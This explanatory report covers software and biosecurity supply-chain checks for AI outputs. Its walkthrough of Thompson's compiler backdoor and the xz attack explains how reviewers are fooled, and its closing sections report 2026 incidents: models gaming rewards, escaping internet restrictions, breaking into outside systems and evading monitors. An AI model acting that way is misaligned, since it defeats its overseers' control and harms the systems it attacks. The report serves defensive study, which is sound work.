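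Screening checks whether a molecule is dangerous but doesn't test whether it does what the customer wants. If an AI system deliberately designs a therapeutic protein to break down too early, the order will go through. Laboratory tests and clinical trials have to find that kind of fault, which can take years.

Nucleic acid screening was voluntary for a long time. Researchers showed in 2002 that they could build a virus chemically, and suppliers got their first screening software in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In April 2024 the US government required recipients of federal life-science research funding to buy from suppliers that follow its screening rules. The president then ordered agencies in May 2025 to revise or replace those rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic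 Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening tools that NIST, the US standards institute, has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

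NIST will also test the tools and the suppliers with simulated attacks, whereas the 2024 rules relied on suppliers' own declarations. This is much like seeding code with faults to measure how well reviewers work, and it should give the first official detection rates. But the work depends on funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

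The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could change it. A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). On 12 November, NTI was still urging Congress to combine it with a House bill and pass the result.

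Leaders of DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting a law that would require screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers also have a commercial reason to support it. Screening costs money and delays orders, and Gammack warns that a competitor who skips it may win the business.

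The UK, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that US rules on market access could also lead suppliers elsewhere to screen so they can sell to American customers.

Some dangerous orders would escape screening even if suppliers met ambitious targets. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers, and 90% correctly identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers to the suppliers that screen, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all suppliers would recognise a dangerous order. A dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen supplier would then have a 28% chance of escaping detection. Someone with bad intentions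 would look for a supplier that lets orders through, which is why Monrad and colleagues also want to make such suppliers hard to identify.

### Designs unlike any before

AI systems can produce designs that look nothing like earlier ones, so it matters whether a check relies on familiarity.

| | Finished chip | Structure | DNA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker compares it with | The approved layout | An independent calculation | Known hazards |
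| Checker needs | Layout files and a suitable microscope | Drawings, loads, and data on materials and soil | The sequence, a database of hazards, and the customer's identity and purpose |
| Main cost | One to two days of imaging for a small chip, which is destroyed | Weeks of engineers' time | Staff time for flagged orders |
| Can the checker judge an unfamiliar design? | Yes, but only whether the chip matches it | Mostly, where known physics applies | Not reliably |

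Equivalence checkers and image comparison can check a chip even if its cells are arranged in a way that no engineer would have chosen or can explain, so it hardly matters whether the design is familiar. But these methods don't establish whether the original description of the chip was safe.

Structural engineers can analyse a shape that nobody has built, because the laws of mechanics still apply. But their standards and rules of thumb come from experience with ordinary structures, so they become less reliable as a design gets more unusual. Engineers can compensate with scale models, wind-tunnel tests and trial loads, which make the check slower and more expensive.

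Biologists can't yet reliably predict what an entirely new molecule will do in a living body, so suppliers have mostly judged sequences by their resemblance to known hazards. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned sequences had exposed gaps in screening tools, which the tools' developers then narrowed.

The 2024 rules would have required suppliers to start judging sequences by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram reported that the government still hadn't published the promised guidance on how to do this. The new policy makes NIST responsible for both the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm that identifies them, but it doesn't make function any easier to predict.

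Checks on the customer don't depend on the sequence, so a supplier who can't tell what an unfamiliar molecule does can still ask who wants it and why, and refuse the order if the answers aren't convincing. These checks work less well when an honest laboratory orders a molecule that an AI system designed. The laboratory can truthfully say why it wants the molecule, but it may know no more than the supplier about what else it does.

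## Making sure the product that runs is the text that was approved

A buyer with the right microscope can compare a finished chip with its approved layout. Software needs a similar comparison because people approve source code, but computers run a program that other tools build from it.

In the accounting example, a colleague approves the four files the coding agent changed. The agent could then push another edit before the merge. The compiler could add something during the build. If the company distributes its software as a release package, whoever assembles the package could include a file the colleague never saw. The build also fetches outside components, whose authors can change them at any time.

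### Thompson's compiler

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed that a compiler can put a backdoor into a program and leave no trace of it in any source code. He credited the idea to an Air Force report on the security of Multics, an older operating system.

The trick works because programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the existing version to compile the next one. A compiler can therefore pass on information that its source no longer contains. Thompson's harmless example was the code \v, which stands for a control character with the number 11. To add \v to the compiler, a programmer first has to write the number 11 in its source. After compiling that version, he can replace the 11 with \v, because the new compiler already translates \v to 11. From then on, the number exists only in the binary, the file of machine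 instructions that the computer runs.

A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler recognises the Unix login program, it produces a version that also accepts a password the attacker knows. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source will notice the rule.
2. He adds a second rule. When the compiler recognises its own source, it inserts both rules into the new compiler.
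3. He compiles this source and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He deletes both rules from the source. Whenever somebody compiles the clean source with the official compiler, the new binary contains both rules again.

Reviewers could now read every line of the login program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had picked the compiler only as an example, and thought the same attack would be even harder to detect in lower-level parts of the computer, such as a processor's microcode.

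The attacker's rules have to keep recognising both programs as their source changes, but he needs to control the compiler only once. An organisation should therefore keep its coding agents away from the machines that hold its build tools.

### Wheeler's second compiler

A second compiler can expose the trick, but compiling the compiler with itself won't. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) explains how to do this.

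Let A be the suspect compiler's binary, s its source and T a different compiler. Write A(s) for the binary that A produces when it compiles s. In the simplest case A(s) = A, which means that the compiler reproduces itself exactly. Thompson's corrupted compiler also passes this test, because it puts its rules back in. The checker then compiles the source twice, first with T and then with the result:

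B = T(s)

C = B(s)

If C = A, bit for bit, the suspect binary matches its source.

A and B consist of different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But if T translated s correctly, B behaves as s specifies. If A is also a faithful translation of s, A and B produce the same output from the same input, so C = B(s) = A(s) = A. If A contains Thompson's rules, C won't, and A and C will differ.

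The method assumes that T has no hidden rule that reacts to s. T can be slow, have bugs that don't affect s, or contain backdoors aimed at other programs. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor.

That assumption is less safe if the same AI system has worked on both compilers. One solution is to choose a compiler for T that is old enough that no AI system has touched it. The compiler being checked also has to produce the same output each time, or harmless differences, such as a date in the file, will look like an attack. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to s, so somebody still has to read s.

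### The xz backdoor

The xz attacker changed the release package rather than the compiler. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements to the compression project in October 2021. The second appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds, a technique for detecting tampering. The volunteer who ran the project came under pressure, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release in March 2023.

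In February 2024, Jia Tan added files to the public source of xz that looked like test data but contained hidden code. A release package published a day later included an altered build file that was not in the public source. When a Linux distribution built xz from that package, the build file moved the hidden code from the test data into the finished library. The build file did nothing in most other builds, probably to make the problem harder to investigate.

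The engineer Andres Freund found the backdoor by chance because remote logins on his test systems were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 seconds without it. He might never have investigated if the attacker's code had run faster. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to xz itself. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release, when the affected versions were mostly in test editions of Linux. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis that found nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz.

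### Which checks would have exposed the xz backdoor

Comparing the release package with the public source would have revealed the altered file. Nobody did this routinely, partly because many projects add files for legitimate reasons when they prepare a release, so a reviewer would have had to notice one bad file among many legitimate ones.

Distributions can avoid the problem by building directly from the public source. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) looked at about 61 Debian packages that internet-facing servers depend on and found that only 10 used an archive generated automatically from the source. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched xz to the public source the day before Freund's announcement.

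Comparing a package with its source also requires knowing which version of the source it came from. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps people check programs against their source, describes VCAligner, a tool that matches files by their contents. Its developers tested it on 2,984 Python packages. The version labels that projects attach to their releases worked for 85% of the packages. For the rest, relying on labels would have left more than 10.3 million changes to check, and VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000.

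Another option is to build the program from independently obtained source and compare the finished files, as *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes. In the XZ attack, the backdoored library would have differed from a clean one. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) explains that the attack would have failed if the build system had kept test files out of reach during compilation.

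Several well-known checks would have missed the backdoor. The release signature would have been valid, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign it. A public log of signatures would have recorded an authorised maintainer signing a release, though *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that such a log would have made the attack significantly harder. Wheeler's method would have found nothing wrong with the compiler. Comparing builds made by different people from the same bad package would not have exposed the backdoor either, because every build would have produced the same library.

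### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the program. Independent groups can then build the program and compare their copies with the published version. If somebody tampered with one build machine, its output will differ from everyone else's.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. In *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), the most common causes are timestamps and the names of build folders. Removing these differences takes a lot of tedious work, but any that remain could hide a malicious one.

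Debian is close to finishing this work. On 9 May 2026, independent rebuilds matched 97.2% of the packages for standard PCs in its next release, and 98.3% of the packages that run on any type of processor. In a harsher Reproducible Builds test that varies the build conditions, the figure for PCs was 95.4%. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages must now be reproducible to enter the next release, and that existing ones must not become less reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

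Other software is much further behind. Reproducible Builds summarises a study of 12,180 popular Python releases by Jens Dietrich and colleagues, in which two rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. When the source matched, a program that ignores harmless differences could accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds as equivalent. But that program must then be trusted too, because an attacker could look for a harmful difference that it ignores.

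Rebuilding also gets harder with time. Another group tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds were still identical to the originals, so about 78% of all the versions were still reproducible. Missing components caused most of the failures. An organisation that wants to check a program years later has to keep copies of everything that went into it.

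Reproducible builds don't protect against Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. The rebuilds will match, and all will contain the backdoor. Some of the groups should therefore use compilers that have passed Wheeler's test.

### Signed records of where a program came from

Rebuilding every program takes a lot of resources, so organisations also use provenance, a verifiable record of which source and which process produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that began at Google, defines levels based on how hard the record is to fake.

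| Build level | What it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The program could come from anywhere |
| 1 | A record of how somebody built the program | The builder can write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Someone who controls a build may be able to interfere with the service |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The service itself may have a flaw |

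The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for coding agents because they can often edit the build instructions. At level 2, an agent might obtain the signing key during a build and sign a false record, but at level 3 it can't access the key.

A distribution that required this kind of record, tracing each package to the public source through a build service, would have rejected the xz release package, which Jia Tan put together personally. The attacker could then have put the altered build file in the public source too. That would have been riskier, although nobody had noticed the hidden code already there.

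### Approving a hash

A provenance record can show which source code went into a program, but the organisation also has to know that somebody approved that code. It can make sure by tying the approval to a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit value, and changing a single character in the file gives a different one.

When a reviewer approves a text t, the system signs its hash H(t). Before the build, it calculates the hash of the text t′ that it is about to use, and continues only if

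H(t′) = H(t)

Any edit after approval changes the source's hash and voids the approval. The build service then records the hashes of the source and the finished program. The company's servers can block any program without a signed record linking it to an approved source.

Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash. A saboteur who writes both versions has an easier task, because he can use any harmless and harmful texts whose hashes match, but he would still need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts. The older SHA-1 method is weaker, and in 2017 researchers produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash. Git, the most common system for storing source code, has traditionally used SHA-1, so signing a separate SHA-256 hash is safer.

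The hash should cover everything that can affect the product, including build scripts, settings, test files and the list of outside components. In the xz case, an approval that covered only the program's ordinary source files would have missed the attack. If the organisation normalises AI output before review, it should calculate the hash from the normalised version.

Merging two separately approved changes may produce text that does something neither approver saw. The system should hash the merged version and show a reviewer how it differs from the approved versions.

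The drawback is that even correcting a spelling mistake voids an approval, and coding agents may make many small edits in response to comments. Reviewers who have to approve the same change five times may stop reading it. Showing them only the lines changed since their last approval reduces the work.

### Packages that don't exist

Approved text often names outside packages, and AI systems sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker can register a package under the missing name and wait for someone to install it. This is called slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

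In the best-known early study, published in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 21.7% of the packages that open-source models named didn't exist, compared with 5.2% for commercial models. The models came out in 2023 and 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named didn't exist, and DeepSeek's open model did about as well as the commercial ones. For the latest version, from November 2026, Churilov checked every name against the live registries. Earlier versions reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as wrong. This happened because, in Python, the name a program uses for a component can differ from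 the name of the package that contains it.

The models answered without searching the registries, so a coding agent that looks up packages may do better. Smaller models may do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, and 11.5% when they could use retrieved information.

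Attackers don't seem to have exploited the names that models invent much yet. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. His list of the names that all five models invent had accidentally been online for most of that time. Those names were no more likely to be registered than the others, but the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

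By a rough estimate, 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of those names get registered. If the registered names are as common as the others, an organisation that receives 10,000 answers a month would see about three registered names a month. Most would probably be harmless, but an attacker would choose the names that models invent most often. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' models. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

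An insider can also make a deliberate attack look like one of these mistakes by registering a plausible package and adding its name to AI-written code.

### Allow-lists and pinned versions

Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker may have already created it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

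An allow-list is safer. The organisation keeps a list of packages that somebody has examined, and its build machines can download only those, preferably from an internal copy. An invented package name then causes the build to fail, whether or not an attacker has registered it. When an agent needs a new package, a person examines it and the packages it depends on before deciding whether to add it. The agent must not be able to edit the list.

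The organisation should also pin versions, which means recording the exact version and hash of every package. Otherwise, a build next month could use different code from what passed the tests today, even if nobody at the company has changed anything. With pinned versions, an update appears as a change to the approved text that somebody can review.

Neither measure would have kept out a bad release of a trusted package. xz would have been on most allow-lists, and an organisation that updated its pinned version at the wrong time would have approved the backdoor. Waiting before each update helps. PyPI removed the malicious package from the July 2026 incident after about an hour, so a one-day wait would have been enough, while xz would have required about five weeks. But waiting delays security fixes, which an organisation should be able to install sooner. It also works only if others install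 new versions earlier. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was using a test edition that had already adopted the new version.

### A fault in the approved text

These checks cannot catch a flaw that was already in the approved text. If the colleague at the accounting company approved a login routine with a secret thirty-character password, the hash would match the approval, the build record would be genuine, independent rebuilds would give identical files, and Wheeler's method would confirm that the compiler added nothing. Every server would then accept the secret password.

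Levsen makes the same point about reproducible builds, which he says do not make insecure software secure. Until somebody discovers the fault, good records show only that the company is running the code it approved. After that, they help people identify which products contain the fault, who requested the change and who approved it.

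## What is lost when output is restricted for safety

Even a careful review pipeline misses some planted faults. An organisation can reduce the danger by accepting less output from the AI system, for example a yes-or-no answer instead of a program. But if it needed the program, somebody has to write it by hand, or the organisation has to do without it.

### From yes or no to whole programs

Every restriction leaves the system some choice about what to answer. If it can pick one of n answers, each answer carries at most log₂ n bits of information.

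| Output the organisation accepts | Work it still permits | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Checking a claim or a proposal | 1 bit |
| A choice from a fixed list | Sorting, diagnosis, picking a design | 4 bits for 16 options, about 10 bits for 1,000 |
| Short text for an expert | Advice, explanations, new ideas | At most about 6,600 bits for 1,000 keyboard characters |
| A provable answer | Some mathematics, schedules, circuits and programs | 1 bit if only one answer is valid, more if several are |
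| Code for an isolated test system | Experiments and prototypes | At most about 2.6 million bits for 10,000 lines, but only the test results need to leave |
| Code for general use | Almost anything | The same 2.6 million bits, all of which leave |

In the accounting example, an engineer limited to yes-or-no questions could ask whether the download fails because the report is too large. The engineer has to think of that cause first, because the system can't suggest one. If the system can choose from a list of the program's 16 main parts, it can identify the faulty one, unless the cause isn't on the list.

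A system restricted to short text can still suggest an overlooked cause of a bug. The engineer then writes the repair, so a harmful suggestion gets into the program only if the engineer types it in. This works best with an expert, since a beginner might copy out bad advice. The organisation also loses most of the time it hoped to save, because an agent might need only ten minutes for a repair that takes the engineer a day.

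Provable answers can be long and still leave the system almost no choice. If an organisation asks for the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, smaller one first, only one answer is right, and the system can only give it or withhold it. But a delivery schedule with 20 stops in any order allows about 61 bits of choice. Asking for the shortest route removes nearly all of that choice, provided somebody can check that no shorter route exists.

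In an isolated test system, the agent could write ten versions of the download feature and run them on invented data. If the engineers learn only which version was fastest, about 3.3 bits of information leave the system. That result is useful for research, but the customers still can't download their reports.

Most of the 2.6 million bits for a program are its visible text. After normalisation, the part that can carry a hidden message is much smaller, about 200 bits in the earlier example.

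Small answers also add up. A system that answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions a day releases 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit encryption keys, so an organisation worried about leaks needs to limit the total. At one bit per character, an engineer could even extract the whole 10,000-line program with 400,000 questions, and the result would contain the same planted fault as a direct copy of the file.

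The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Wrongly answering yes when asked whether a bridge is strong enough to open takes only one bit, but it could get people killed.

### Confining an advanced AI to answering questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this kind of restriction for AI systems that might become far more intelligent than people. The paper uses the term "Oracle AI" for a system that does not act in the world except by answering questions.

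Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future, possibly towards flawed goals. Making such systems safe in general had proved considerably harder than expected. An Oracle AI, which only answers questions, might still have flawed goals, but it would have fewer ways to pursue them. People could ask it about medicine or engineering and make the decisions themselves.

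The main objection is that the system still affects the world through people who act on its answers, and an answer nobody acts on is harmless but nearly useless. If a city asks an Oracle AI which of five water-treatment plants to build and then builds the one it names, the system has affected the water supply without controlling any machinery.

Confinement still has some value. A system that acts directly can take thousands of steps before anybody looks, whereas a question-answering system needs a person to carry out each one, and that person can refuse or ask somebody else. But people may stop checking once the answers have been right for a long time. They would also most want a superintelligent system's help with questions they can't answer themselves, and those answers are the hardest for them to check unless the system can supply a proof. The paper concludes that an Oracle AI might be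 safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

Since 2012, AI companies have mostly chosen not to hold output for human review. Much of the commercial value of today's coding agents comes from acting without waiting for a person's approval.

### A rule for releasing an output

An organisation can compare the value of an output with the harm it might do. Let V be the value, R the cost of review, p the chance that the output is malicious, e the escape probability and L the loss if a malicious output gets through. The organisation should accept the output if

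V − R > p × e × L

The left side is the gain from a harmless output minus the cost of reviewing it. The right side is the average loss from malicious outputs that pass review.

Suppose a code change is worth $5,000, review costs $1,000 and misses half of all planted faults, and a successful attack would cost $10 million. The gain after paying for review is $4,000. If p is the probability that the change contains a planted fault, the average loss is p × 0.5 × $10 million, or p × $5 million. The change is worth accepting if p is below 4,000/5,000,000, or 1 in 1,250.

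| Change to the example | p must be below |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,250 |
| V rises to $10,000 | 1 in 556 |
| R rises to $3,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| e falls to 0.1 | 1 in 250 |
| R rises to $3,000 and e falls to 0.1 | 1 in 500 |
| L rises to $1 billion | 1 in 125,000 |
| L falls to $100,000 | 1 in 12.5 |

In practice, the loss from a fault matters most because it varies so much. Two changes of the same length may differ tenfold in value, but a fault in a payment system can easily do ten thousand times as much damage as one on a help page. If review costs more than the output is worth, reviewing and releasing it isn't worthwhile at any value of p.

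R should include the cost of waiting. If the change loses $100 in value each day, a two-week queue adds $1,400 to R, and p has to be below about 1 in 1,900.

The same figures can be used to work out how much review is worth paying for. Suppose each reading costs $1,000, each reader independently finds half of the planted faults, and staff can read a change at most twice. Releasing the change unread is best if p is below 1 in 5,000, one reading is best between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,500, and two readings are best between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 833. Above that, rejecting the change is best. This calculation leaves out accidental faults, which are a good reason to read some changes even when p is tiny.

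The rule uses averages, so it suits losses that an organisation can absorb. At the limit of 1 in 1,250, a company that accepts 10,000 such changes a month would receive about eight malicious ones and miss four, losing $40 million. That equals its entire gain from the changes, at $4,000 each. A company should set a much stricter limit if a single missed change could bankrupt it or kill people.

### Why p is the hardest term to know

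An organisation can look up what its reviewers cost and estimate what a change is worth. It can measure e roughly by seeding faults and work out L from what the program has access to, but it has no comparable way to find p.

A clean record is limited evidence of safety, because reviewers may have missed malicious outputs. If 10,000 past outputs included no malicious ones, the rate would be below about 1 in 3,300 with 95% confidence, well within the limit. But the organisation knows only that its reviewers found none. If they recognise 21% of planted faults, as with the unchecked number in the 2021 experiment, the rate could be as high as 1 in 700, which is above the limit.

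The record may also come from an older model, or from a time when nobody had a reason to attack. Saboteurs prefer valuable targets and weak checks, so p tends to rise with L and with e. And if a model has acquired a harmful goal, all its outputs may become dangerous at once. An average of 1 in 1,250 could mean either that one change in 1,250 is bad or that there is a 1 in 1,250 chance that every change is bad.

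Testing the model before release isn't enough either. After the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems, Anthropic admitted that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, but it says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find in advance.

OpenAI had a similar experience in September, when a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said its training had already been penalising this behaviour correctly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So a developer can train a model against a behaviour and still not know how often it will occur.

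### What OpenAI gave up

The 2026 restrictions mostly applied to training and testing, where the companies' own models had attacked outside systems. These restrictions give some idea of what is lost when an organisation stops work for safety reasons instead of reviewing it.

OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. It also reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

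The post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It does quantify the ongoing computing power needed for monitoring, which is roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, points out that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack weren't enough. On 20 September a model that was supposed to be offline reached an outside chatbot. Its task was to find information about a blog post's author, not to take part in a hacking exercise. According to Business Standard, OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models. It also permanently abandoned that model's training.

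OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all the services that still had some outside connection. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting it.

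METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risk, reported on 22 October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has not restored live internet access, and its models now train on a stored collection of web pages. The company says they don't need the live internet for training or for most evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If so, OpenAI loses much less from this restriction than it did from the pauses. It intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would have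 to achieve.

OpenAI also limited a finished product, GPT-6 Astra. It released the model on 3 September and called it state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Two days earlier, it had said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, which makes attacks harder but also denies the same help to a small company that wants to find security flaws in its own systems. OpenAI said at the launch that it planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

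### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic had begun restricting its own work before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a model that had started to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and put those back only after repairs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also says that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

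After the July incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By 31 August the outside tests and most of the training had resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a better automatic monitor. In *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, Dey describes this approach as apparently narrower than OpenAI's, which slowed much of its model development.

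In October, after finding more cases of Claude misusing real websites, some of them run by government agencies, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Anthropic judged the new cases much less serious than the earlier incidents. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others, which reduced its ability to compare Claude with other models.

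### Reviewing everything and accepting the delay

Some people think an organisation should review every output, however long that takes. If nobody knows p and a bad enough loss would be permanent, the organisation can at least predict what it would lose by waiting. Reviewing everything also leaves a saboteur no unreviewed category in which to hide a fault.

Because reviewers are scarce, an organisation can review everything only if it also produces less. Otherwise reviewers approve changes without reading them. Suppose it receives 1,000 changes a month and staff can read 200 properly. If each change is worth $5,000, holding back the other 800 gives up $4 million a month. If each unread change has a probability p of causing a $10 million loss, releasing those 800 costs 800 × p × $10 million a month on average. That is $800,000 if p is 1 in 10,000 and $8 million if it is 1 in 1,000. The two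 policies cost the same when p is 1 in 2,000. Reviewing everything is therefore reasonable for an organisation with a great deal to lose or good reason to distrust its AI system, but very expensive for most others.

### Reviewing by risk

Reviewing by risk means applying the release rule separately to each kind of output, with strict checks where L is high and light checks elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this in August. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments but kept others running.

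Their experience also shows how the method can fail. Before July, OpenAI mostly monitored internal use of its best models and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the most dangerous, but the attack on Hugging Face came during an evaluation. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most, software only checked a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It now says its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

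These failures are a good reason to combine ranking with random sampling, and to revise the ranking when reviewers find a problem in a sample. Reviewing by risk still seems the best general policy, because the possible losses vary much more from one output to another than the effort of review does.

### Containment and recovery after release

Another approach is to release quickly, limit what each program can reach, watch it closely and reverse any change that causes trouble. Its supporters can point out that no review finds everything, so an organisation needs a way to recover in any case. A good recovery process might also let the organisation do less review.

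In the simplest case, the loss grows with time:

L = h × t

where h is the harm per hour and t is the number of hours until somebody stops the program. At $10,000 an hour, a fault that runs for 1,000 hours costs the $10 million in the example. If the company restores the old version after one hour, it loses $10,000, and the release rule would accept the change even if p were as high as 0.8. Giving a new version to 1% of customers first would reduce h as well.

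This argument is strong when faults are accidental, since those tend to appear soon after release. A planted fault can be designed to stay inactive until every customer has the new version. The cost also keeps growing until somebody notices the fault. The xz backdoor was public for 34 days, which at $10,000 an hour would be about $8 million. If an attacker steals everything in the first minute, a rollback comes too late to help.

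People can also be slow to act on a warning. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. In September, a run's automatic stop didn't work as expected, and staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

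Containment may also become harder as models improve. In July, OpenAI described a model that often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. An organisation that relies on containment has to keep testing it against its newest models.

### Competition and the limits of rollback

A company that waits for review may lose customers to one that doesn't. AI developers say delay can also make the world less safe if a less careful company takes the lead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke in August of "an incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere.

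Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the added safety would justify this burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI has since chosen the less drastic option of cutting off only the models in training.

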